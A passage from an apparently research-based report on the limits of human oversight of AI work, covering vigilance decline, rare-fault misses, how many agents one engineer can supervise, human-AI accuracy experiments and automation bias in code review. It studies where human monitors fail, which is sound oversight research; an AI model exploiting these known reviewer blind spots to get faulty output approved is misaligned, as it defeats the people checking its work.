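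The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski raise a more serious objection, reported by Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. They argue that the limit holds for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that the measurements all come from behaviour, so a faster inner stream of plans remains possible, although nobody has shown that one exists.

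Planning and reviewing are deliberate, so the first objection barely applies to the human's work in a composite system. But the 10-bit figure is a poor guide to how long those jobs take. Approving or rejecting a pull request conveys one bit. An engineer who takes twenty minutes to decide produces information at about one twelve-thousandth of the typist's rate, but she has spent that time reading the change and working out what it does. Counting bits is just as misleading for a planner's short instructions because, as Jiang explains, a few words can draw on everything the speaker and listener already share.

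### Watching for rare faults

Researchers who measure speed assume that the person is paying attention. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a blank dial one small step a second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in later half hours. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

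Later experiments found that the decline comes faster when signals are faint or events follow each other quickly. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think continuous watching is hard work that uses up attention, while others think monotony lets the mind wander. The cause determines whether monitors need rest or something to do. Under either explanation, an engineer who watches the output of eight agents all afternoon is less likely to catch a problem at four o'clock than at one.

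Reviewing differs from watching because the material stays in front of the reviewer until she moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction for radiologists and airport screeners. But reviewers, too, are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images for target objects. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. Experience does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers looking for hazards.

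People may miss rare targets partly out of habit. After a long run of empty images, they get quicker at answering "nothing there", and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* offers this as an explanation for some cases. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people, and attributed the misses of rare targets mainly to drifting attention.

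The effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets among the real images, a popular idea for keeping people alert, made screening no more sensitive than having two people screen.

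As an AI makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers may miss a larger share of them, because the mistakes become rarer. Suppose Wolfe's miss rates applied to the engineer and she reviewed 1,000 changes from each of two agents. If half of the old agent's changes were faulty, she would miss 35 of the 500 faults. If 1% of the new agent's changes were faulty, she would miss 3 of the 10. The new agent is still much safer. But although its fault rate is fifty times lower, the number of faults she misses is only about twelve times lower. A team that measured her catching 93% of the old agent's faults would overestimate the share she would catch from the new one.

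Random sampling also works less well when faults are rare. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen changes and finds no fault, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all changes are faulty, provided that she notices every fault she reads. If she misses 30% of faults, she can be equally confident only that fewer than about 1.4% are faulty.

It is uncertain how far the prevalence effect applies to text and code. Experiments on it have used letters, X-ray images, skin lesions and road scenes, where the searcher knows what a target looks like and only has to say whether it is there. A code reviewer can run tests and follow the logic line by line, which may make her less likely to miss errors. But she may also be looking for something that is absent, such as a missing check on combined discounts, which could make her more likely to miss them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides the closest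 evidence, from interviews. It found that people matched their checking of AI output to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking, in one case when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. These accounts make it plausible that reliable output lowers attention, but they don't include miss rates. Wolfe's miss rates of 7% and 30% should not be used in a model of code review as if they had been measured there.

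### How many machines one person can supervise

The rule of thumb for fan-out, the number of machines one person can run, divides a machine's neglect time (NT), when it works unaided, by its interaction time (IT), when it needs its operator. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) add one for the machine that the operator is attending to at that moment:

FO = NT/IT + 1.

Making the machine a better planner raises fan-out. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. This means the planning robot took up about 43% of its operator's time, and the other robot took up about 60%.

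Neglect time depends partly on the operator's standards. A robot's performance declines the longer its operator ignores it, so Crandall and colleagues (2005) treated neglect time as a point on a curve. An operator who accepts worse performance can therefore run more robots, even if the robots are no better.

Studies by Mary Cummings showed that the basic formula is too optimistic. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added three kinds of waiting to a model of drone control: a drone may wait while the operator deals with another drone, while she reorients herself, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. The predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice drones that needed them. Even when drones needed the operator only in exceptional cases, the prediction fell by 36%. In an earlier experiment, Cummings and Guerlain (2007)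 had operators redirect simulated missiles in flight. The operators coped about as well with 12 missiles as with 8 but did worse with 16, and their performance suffered once they were busy more than about 70% of the time.

If an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the engineer's time, the fan-out is 30/5 + 1, or 7. If the seven agents stopped at regular intervals, she would serve one every five minutes, or 12 an hour, and none would wait.

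Real agents stop at irregular times. With the same averages and the same random variation as in the simple queue, two or three of the seven are sometimes waiting for her, and at other times she has nothing to do. Switching tasks also takes time. Rogers and Monsell (1995) found that switching between two simple laboratory tasks added a few tenths of a second, but recalling the state of a half-finished checkout page takes longer. The last two rows of the table include an assumed two minutes for this.

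| Agents | Timing of stops | Engineer's time per stop | Stops served per hour | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Regular | 5 minutes | 12 | None |
| 7 | Random | 5 minutes | 9.8 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | Random | 5 minutes | 11.5 | 17 minutes |
| 7 | Random | 7 minutes | 7.9 | 16 minutes |
| 4 | Random | 7 minutes | 5.7 | 5 minutes |

Irregular timing and two minutes of reorientation together reduce output to two-thirds of the ideal. Adding agents recovers some of the lost output, but mostly lengthens the queue for the engineer's attention. Only in the last row is the engineer busy less than Cummings and Guerlain's 70% of the time, at 66%. So when the textbook fan-out is seven, the practical limit may be four agents at a time, which is close to the three that Long and colleagues' developers most often ran.

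Delays can also slow the person. In *Impact of delayed response on wearable cognitive assistance*, people followed step-by-step guidance from a wearable device. They carried out the steps 12% more slowly when the device lagged by 1.65 seconds and 26% more slowly when it lagged by 3 seconds, not counting the lag itself. They stayed slower for at least a few steps after the device returned to normal speed. If an agent's slow replies affected the engineer in the same way, a 26% slowdown would turn her five minutes into more than six.

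The person answering the agents' questions can recover part of the loss by choosing which agent to answer first. Wang and colleagues note that if every agent is idle until it gets an answer and all answers take equally long, the best order is from the most harmful delay to the least. In their model, an agent can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer while waiting.

### Planning that takes days

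The longest activities in Zheng and Meister's review last for hours and consist of one small act repeated, such as typing the next character. Each act has a correct outcome, which lets a researcher count bits. The review leaves out activities such as dancing and dreaming, for which throughput would be hard to define. Throughput is also hard to define for deciding what an online shop should build next quarter, because nobody can list the possible plans or mark one as correct.

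Suppose the engineer spends five eight-hour days on a 2,000-word plan. The plan contains about 10,000 bits by the typing calculation, so she produced 0.07 bits a second, less than a hundredth of a typist's rate. Reaction time and typing speed account for almost none of that time. She may have spent it thinking, talking to customers or waiting for sales figures. AI could shorten some of these activities far more than others. An experiment with trials that last seconds cannot show which of them limited her speed.

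Such experiments also end too soon to detect mistakes in planning. A laboratory trial is over once the participant misses a target, but an agent working from a mistaken rule about discounts can run for days without appearing to need human attention. Until somebody notices the losses, the agent's long neglect time raises the calculated fan-out.

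## Experiments comparing human-AI pairs with AI alone

The best evidence on the accuracy claim comes from experiments that score people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Reaction times and miss rates are weaker evidence because they describe a person working alone, and the claim is about human-AI pairs.

### The average result

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They searched three research databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, and followed the citations of the studies they accepted. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments. From the experiments they calculated 370 effect sizes, each a single comparison in standardised units.

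On average, the pairs scored 0.64 units higher than people alone, but 0.23 units lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The pairs scored 0.54 units lower than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but 0.46 units higher than the person alone when the person was better.

One team in the meta-analysis ran several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the pair 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when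 to trust the AI. This would explain why the pair outperformed the AI on birds but not on hotel reviews, though they did not test it.

When participants chose from a fixed set of options, pairs scored 0.27 units below the better of the human and the AI working alone, but they scored 0.19 above it when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain, based on only 34 effect sizes, could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

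These findings are about earlier systems, most of which did not use generative AI. The loss may already have been shrinking by the end of the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

Newer experiments with generative AI have nevertheless produced the same result. The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which draws on almost entirely different studies, found an average loss of 0.35 units (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Excluding eight unusual experiments out of 54 reduces the loss to 0.20. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers describe their own audits of this work as small.

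The update also suggests why results differed between decision and creation tasks. In the newer studies, the AI alone clearly beat people at decision tasks, while the two were about equal at creation tasks. Human-AI pairs may therefore do worse than the AI alone on decision tasks largely because people are weaker at them. If so, stronger models should make these losses more common. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it contains little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

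### Physicians with and without AI

Some of the most careful experiments are in medicine, where the participants are professionals rather than paid online volunteers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients but had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training.

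The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better by copying its answers.

The size of that gap is uncertain. The model's 92% score comes from three runs through six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over the unassisted physicians runs from 2 to 30 points. Graders gave at most two points for the final diagnosis and the rest for plausible alternatives, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. This format may have helped the model, since a language model fills in every part of such a form without tiring. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the proposed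 explanations, such as poor prompting and attachment to a first impression, as untested hypotheses.

A second trial gave a better result for the human-AI pair. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat and follow up patients in five cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. It also added about two minutes to each case.

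*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) gives the AI-alone score for that trial as 43.7%, almost the same as the assisted physicians' 43.0%. Only three of the paper's eight comparisons of physicians with AI include physicians working with the AI. The third is a study by McDuff and colleagues, in which 20 internists and a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2 each listed ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases.

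| Task | AI | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and follow-up, 5 cases | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among ten listed, 302 cases | PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Step-by-step diagnosis, 304 hard cases | MAI-DxO | 36% | No such group | 83% |
| Step-by-step diagnosis, emergency cases | MAI-DxO | 47% | No such group | 80% |

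In the first three rows, the pair scores between the physicians and the AI. It trails the AI by less than one point to sixteen points, so the size of an AI's lead over people does not determine how much of that lead a pair will lose.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings, but the predictions did not consistently improve them. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent when they overlapped. Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated that a hospital would do best to send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

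The last two rows come from Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO is a system that coordinates several language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test used. The physician or AI starts with little information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis, while another language model supplies the findings on request. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had textbooks and online references and 22% for those who had neither, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

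These physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues who would normally help with such cases. Even so, the 47-point lead is far larger than those in the earlier trials. But the study did not test physicians working with MAI-DxO, who might have scored 60% by rejecting its better answers or 90% by catching its worst ones. Microsoft's planned hospital study will again compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

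### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

A careful reviewer can make an accurate AI worse. Suppose that an AI checker judges 950 of 1,000 pull requests correctly and the engineer reviews its verdicts. She corrects 20 of its 50 errors but wrongly overrules 28 of its correct verdicts. The pair is then right in

950 + 20 − 28 = 942

cases, or 94.2%, compared with 95% for the checker alone. She caught 40% of the errors and left 97% of the correct verdicts alone, yet the team would have had more correct verdicts without her.

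Let a be the AI's accuracy, f the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes and w the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrules. The accuracy of the pair is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)f,

which is higher than a only if

(1 − a)f > aw.

For the pair to do better than the AI alone, the engineer must fix more answers than she spoils. The errors she misses don't affect the comparison, because they would have gone through without her too. An AI that is right 95% of the time gives 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so f has to be more than 19 times w. The engineer's f is 40% and her w is about 2.9%, so her f is less than 14 times her w.

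The same engineer would be useful with a weaker checker. If the checker were right 80% of the time and her habits stayed the same, she would correct 80 errors in 1,000 cases and overturn about 24 correct verdicts, raising accuracy to 85.6%. If it were right 99% of the time, she would correct 4 errors and overturn about 29 correct verdicts, lowering accuracy to 96.5%. She stops helping once the checker's accuracy passes about 93%. In practice, that threshold might be lower, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It might also be higher, if she became more reluctant to overrule the checker as it improved.

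A human-AI pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. Per hundred answers, people who judged hotel reviews with the AI's help introduced four more errors than they corrected, while those who classified birds corrected 17 more than they introduced.

An error count also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the engineer made her 20 corrections by catching faulty changes that the checker had passed, and spoiled 28 verdicts by sending sound changes back for rewriting. Leaving aside the cost of her time, her review saves the shop money if a faulty change costs more than 1.4 times as much as a needless rewrite. A faulty change that makes the shop sell at a loss for a weekend costs far more than that. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person may be worth keeping if they prevent rare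 but very serious errors, even when an AI is more accurate on average. Most of the experiments in their meta-analysis report only a single measure of overall accuracy, so they cannot detect this benefit.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed rule for combining a human's and an AI's probability estimates is safe in every situation. A team might try such a rule as a safer option if the engineer overrules the checker at the wrong times. It could ask both how likely each change is to be sound, then follow the more confident one or average their answers.

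Their model covers questions with two possible answers. Each party, human or AI, gives a probability p that the answer is yes. Each is calibrated, meaning that the answer is yes in a share p of the cases to which that party assigns p. A party working alone answers yes when its probability is above one half. A rule for combining the parties takes all their probabilities and returns yes or no, always giving the same output for the same inputs. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party in any possible situation, which is a low standard. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except where another party is completely certain.

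An example with 100 pull requests shows how a sensible rule can fail. The percentages are each party's probability that a change is sound.

| Number of changes | Engineer | AI checker | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 88% | 88% | Sound |
| 10 | 88% | 33% | Faulty |
| 10 | 33% | 88% | Faulty |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | Sound |

Both parties are calibrated. The engineer gives 85 changes an 88% chance of being sound, and 75 of them are. The engineer gives the other 15 a 33% chance, and five of them are sound. The checker's estimates have the same totals. Each party alone is right about 85 changes. They disagree about 20 changes, all of them faulty. In each disagreement, one party is 88% confident that the change is sound and the other is 67% confident that it is faulty, so following the more confident party means accepting all 20. That rule is right about only 75 changes, ten fewer than either party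 alone. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result.

A stricter rule, "reject a change if either party doubts it", would get 95 of these changes right. But suppose that in another shop the 20 disputed changes are all sound, five of the 65 that both parties trust are faulty, and the 15 that both doubt are all faulty. Both parties can again be calibrated, giving a 93% chance that a change is sound when they trust it and 40% when they doubt it, and each is again right 85 times in 100. The strict rule now gets 75 right, and following the more confident party gets 95. Which rule does better depends on how disputed changes turn out, and that can't be learned from either party's own track record. The general proof is similar. If a rule does not always follow a given party, it must go against that party at some combination of probabilities, and one can construct a situation in which the party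 is right in just those cases. Joining one such situation for each party produces a case in which the rule does worse than all of them.

Under the exception for certainty, the team can always follow the engineer if she is calibrated and completely certain that a change is faulty, because the checker's assessment can't alter that. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide while the other reviews the decisions and overrides only obvious mistakes. High confidence is not enough to justify an override. In the first table, the engineer was 88% sure that ten changes were sound, but the chance was zero once the checker's assessment was taken into account.

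The theorem shows only that any rule that really combines two opinions will fail in some situation, not how often. It gives no reason to prefer the AI checker to the engineer, since always following either one is equally reliable in the theorem's sense. It also applies only when the team knows nothing about how the two parties' judgments are related. If their errors were independent, combining their judgments could help, for the same reason that a jury's majority can be more accurate than a single juror. Nobody can guarantee that independence for a person and an AI, but the team could learn from past cases who tends to be right when the two disagree.

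### Learning when to defer

Most experiments have given people little chance to learn when to overrule the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which of their answers were right, so they had no way to tell whether overruling the AI helped. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

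Pairs that received feedback did 0.12 units better than the better of the human and the AI working alone, while pairs without feedback did 0.17 units worse. Berger and colleagues estimate the effect of feedback at 0.34 units, with an interval from just below zero to 0.69, and call the evidence tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with pairs doing 0.30 units better with feedback and 0.31 units worse without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can check them against what happened, which could be why the original meta-analysis found no overall benefit from explanations. But only 24 effect sizes came from experiments that combined explanations with feedback. No experiment in the sample varied feedback alone, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways that helped their participants.

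In three studies for which Berger and colleagues also had case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI over time if they had useful signals about when it was right. This reduces the loss, but a person who learns to agree with a better AI can only bring the pair up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, she has to learn which cases she judges better than it does.

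Feedback is harder to get at work than in a laboratory. If the engineer approves a faulty change, she may find out when customers complain, but if she rejects a sound one, nobody releases it and she never learns that the checker was right. She therefore sees the harm from trusting the checker more often than the harm from overruling it, and she could learn to overrule it too often. A team could correct for this by sometimes testing the changes she rejected, though this would take more reviewing time.

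### Evidence about planners

Almost all of this evidence concerns people judging an answer that an AI has already given. About 85% of the effect sizes in the original meta-analysis came from tasks with a fixed set of options. The researchers chose the question, each case had a right answer, and the person made one decision per case. This resembles the engineer's work when she reviews a pull request, but not when she plans, such as when she decides that the shop needs gift cards before a loyalty discount, or drops a feature halfway through because customers don't want it.

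The AI-alone scores also depend on planning that people did beforehand. In Goh and colleagues' trial, clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case, the researchers had refined the prompt over several attempts, and a physician entered it. GPT-4 therefore scored 92% with human planners but no human reviewer. At most, this result supports removing the reviewer from that task, and it doesn't show what would happen without the planners. If an AI needs a person to give it a goal, there may be no AI-alone score for the whole job. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their inclusion rule left out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help.

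Human-AI pairs seem to do better when the person and the AI do different parts of a job. Only three experiments in the original meta-analysis assigned these parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 units could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results relative to the better of the human or AI working alone. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

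Other medical studies suggest that humans may not keep an advantage over AI in planning. MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop, and it did this much better than physicians working alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a study by Liévin and colleagues in which a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash managed simulated patients over several visits. Graders judged 95% of its plans for the first visit appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians', although the physicians had to communicate through an unfamiliar text chat. Both AIs planned well toward goals that the researchers had set, but in neither study did a physician plan together with the AI.

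A direct test of planning would give people, an AI, and human-AI pairs the same long job, let each choose what to do, and compare the results months later. A diagnostic trial can collect hundreds of scored answers in an afternoon, but an online shop that follows one plan for a quarter produces a single result, which also depends on the season and what its competitors do.

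## Experiments on why people accept wrong machine output

Automation bias reduces the number of machine errors that a reviewer catches. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, an AI checker at an online shop marks a sound code change as faulty, and the engineer sends it back. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the checker reports nothing, and the engineer approves a change that wrongly lets customers combine discounts.

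A person who waits for an AI system to flag its errors will often get no warning. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 69% of the runs, no agent or tool flagged a problem, although 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure.

### The flight simulator experiments

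The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran the founding experiments on both errors in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

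The flights contained 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On another six events, the aid gave instructions that contradicted the gauges or map. Students followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average, or 65%.

The aid still improved the students' results overall. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid was right on 88, so students who had it would have done about as well by following it every time.

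Excessive trust does not explain these errors well. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it without looking at gauges on the same screen.

A later experiment suggests that participants in the earlier one failed to check the other information, rather than checking it and preferring the computer. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The text stated how reliable each source was. Across 18 versions of the story, the students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly chose the more reliable source.

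*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both errors by attention. People with several things to do turn their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Because the machine is usually right, nothing bad happens and the habit grows stronger. The review found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. It also covers cases in which people looked at the contradicting information without taking it in. On this account, an engineer who supervises eight agents will accept more wrong output than one who supervises two, even if both trust their agents equally.

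Alberdi et al. object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause and so leads organisations to favour training and new procedures, which do not address every cause. An engineer who reads less because the checker is usually right may be using her limited time sensibly, depending on how serious the missed faults are.

### Radiologists and recruiters

Professionals make commission errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

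The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last column is calculated from the other two for a set like the 40 test mammograms, of which the supposed AI rated 70% correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Implied overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

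Even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. All three groups also misrated about a fifth of those that came with a correct one. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* calls this rejection of good advice algorithmic aversion. Because of it, the two less experienced groups would have been more accurate if they had copied every suggestion. The very experienced group was about one percentage point more accurate than the supposed AI. If it kept handling right and wrong suggestions equally well, its review would no longer improve accuracy once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time.

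*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures to hospitals, because the study measured responses to simulated advice, not a working product. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have affected the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the marks and 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time both with and without the marks. Each percentage comes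 from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

If reliable machines make people inattentive, a better AI might produce a worse team. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each read 44 job applications and judged the applicants' mathematical ability. The right answers came from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. They knew which kind they had, and they practised with feedback before the part that counted.

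Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time on each application than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also scored worse on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The share of correct decisions did not differ statistically significantly between the two groups.

Collins (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the same data in *Human-AI collaboration*. By his reading, recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. The better AI alone would have scored 85%, so its users lost 11 percentage points by overruling it. Collins also doubts that the main result would replicate. The two groups read descriptions of their AI that differed in several words as well as in the percentage, and the difference on the confidence scale was barely statistically significant.

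Dell'Acqua's theoretical model assumes that a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer, so it leaves out the possibility that such a person wrongly overrules a correct AI. This assumption did not hold for his recruiters, since those working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. When the AI was always right, experienced recruiters did worse than less experienced ones because they were more willing to overrule it.

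Automation bias removes the benefit of having a reviewer, but a human-AI pair does worse than the AI alone only when the reviewer overrules correct output. Making reviewers more sceptical therefore improves accuracy only if they can tell which output is wrong.

### A coding agent with hidden faults

The experiment closest to the engineer's own job is the second half of *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study that followed the paper's interviews and tested 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent fault, which the tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

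Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had found the fault. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, suggests one way this can happen. When residents changed their confidence but not their rating after seeing an AI's output, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

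In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did some checking beyond running the required tests. But in 23 cases the extra check was general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases the programmers produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have revealed the fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. In the flight simulator, a glance at the gauges was enough to correct the aid. The programmers had to work out which test to run, so inattention explains only part of their failure. Skill also seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17%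 of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test.

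The 39% rate is specific to this experiment, and it varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A third of the tasks contained a silent fault, a much higher rate than a team would accept from an agent it used every day. People tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. But reviewers at work might try harder, since at least one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks seemed unimportant.

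### What the remedies cost

Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer could complete about 44 tasks at the slower pace or 83 at the faster one. If 60 tasks arrived each day, the faster reviewer would keep up, while the slower one would fall behind by about 16 a day. This comparison overstates how much longer careful review takes, because the 10.8 minutes include correcting the fault, but a reviewer who finds more faults will also spend more time correcting them.

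In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time for reading an examination from 21 seconds to 13. The readers' sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell by 7%, while their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose by 28%. A hospital might accept or refuse this trade-off, depending on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with a false alarm. But in an earlier study cited in the same paper, readers took longer with AI, 72 seconds rather than 63.

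Several remedies that take almost no time have failed in experiments. Skitka tested four remedies in a second simulator study with 144 students. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction. Adding a second crew member doubled the labour but did not help either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. Warnings about a particular system may do less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

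A required check can give false reassurance. The programmers had to run the supplied tests before submitting their code. One said that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct", although the instructions had warned against this.

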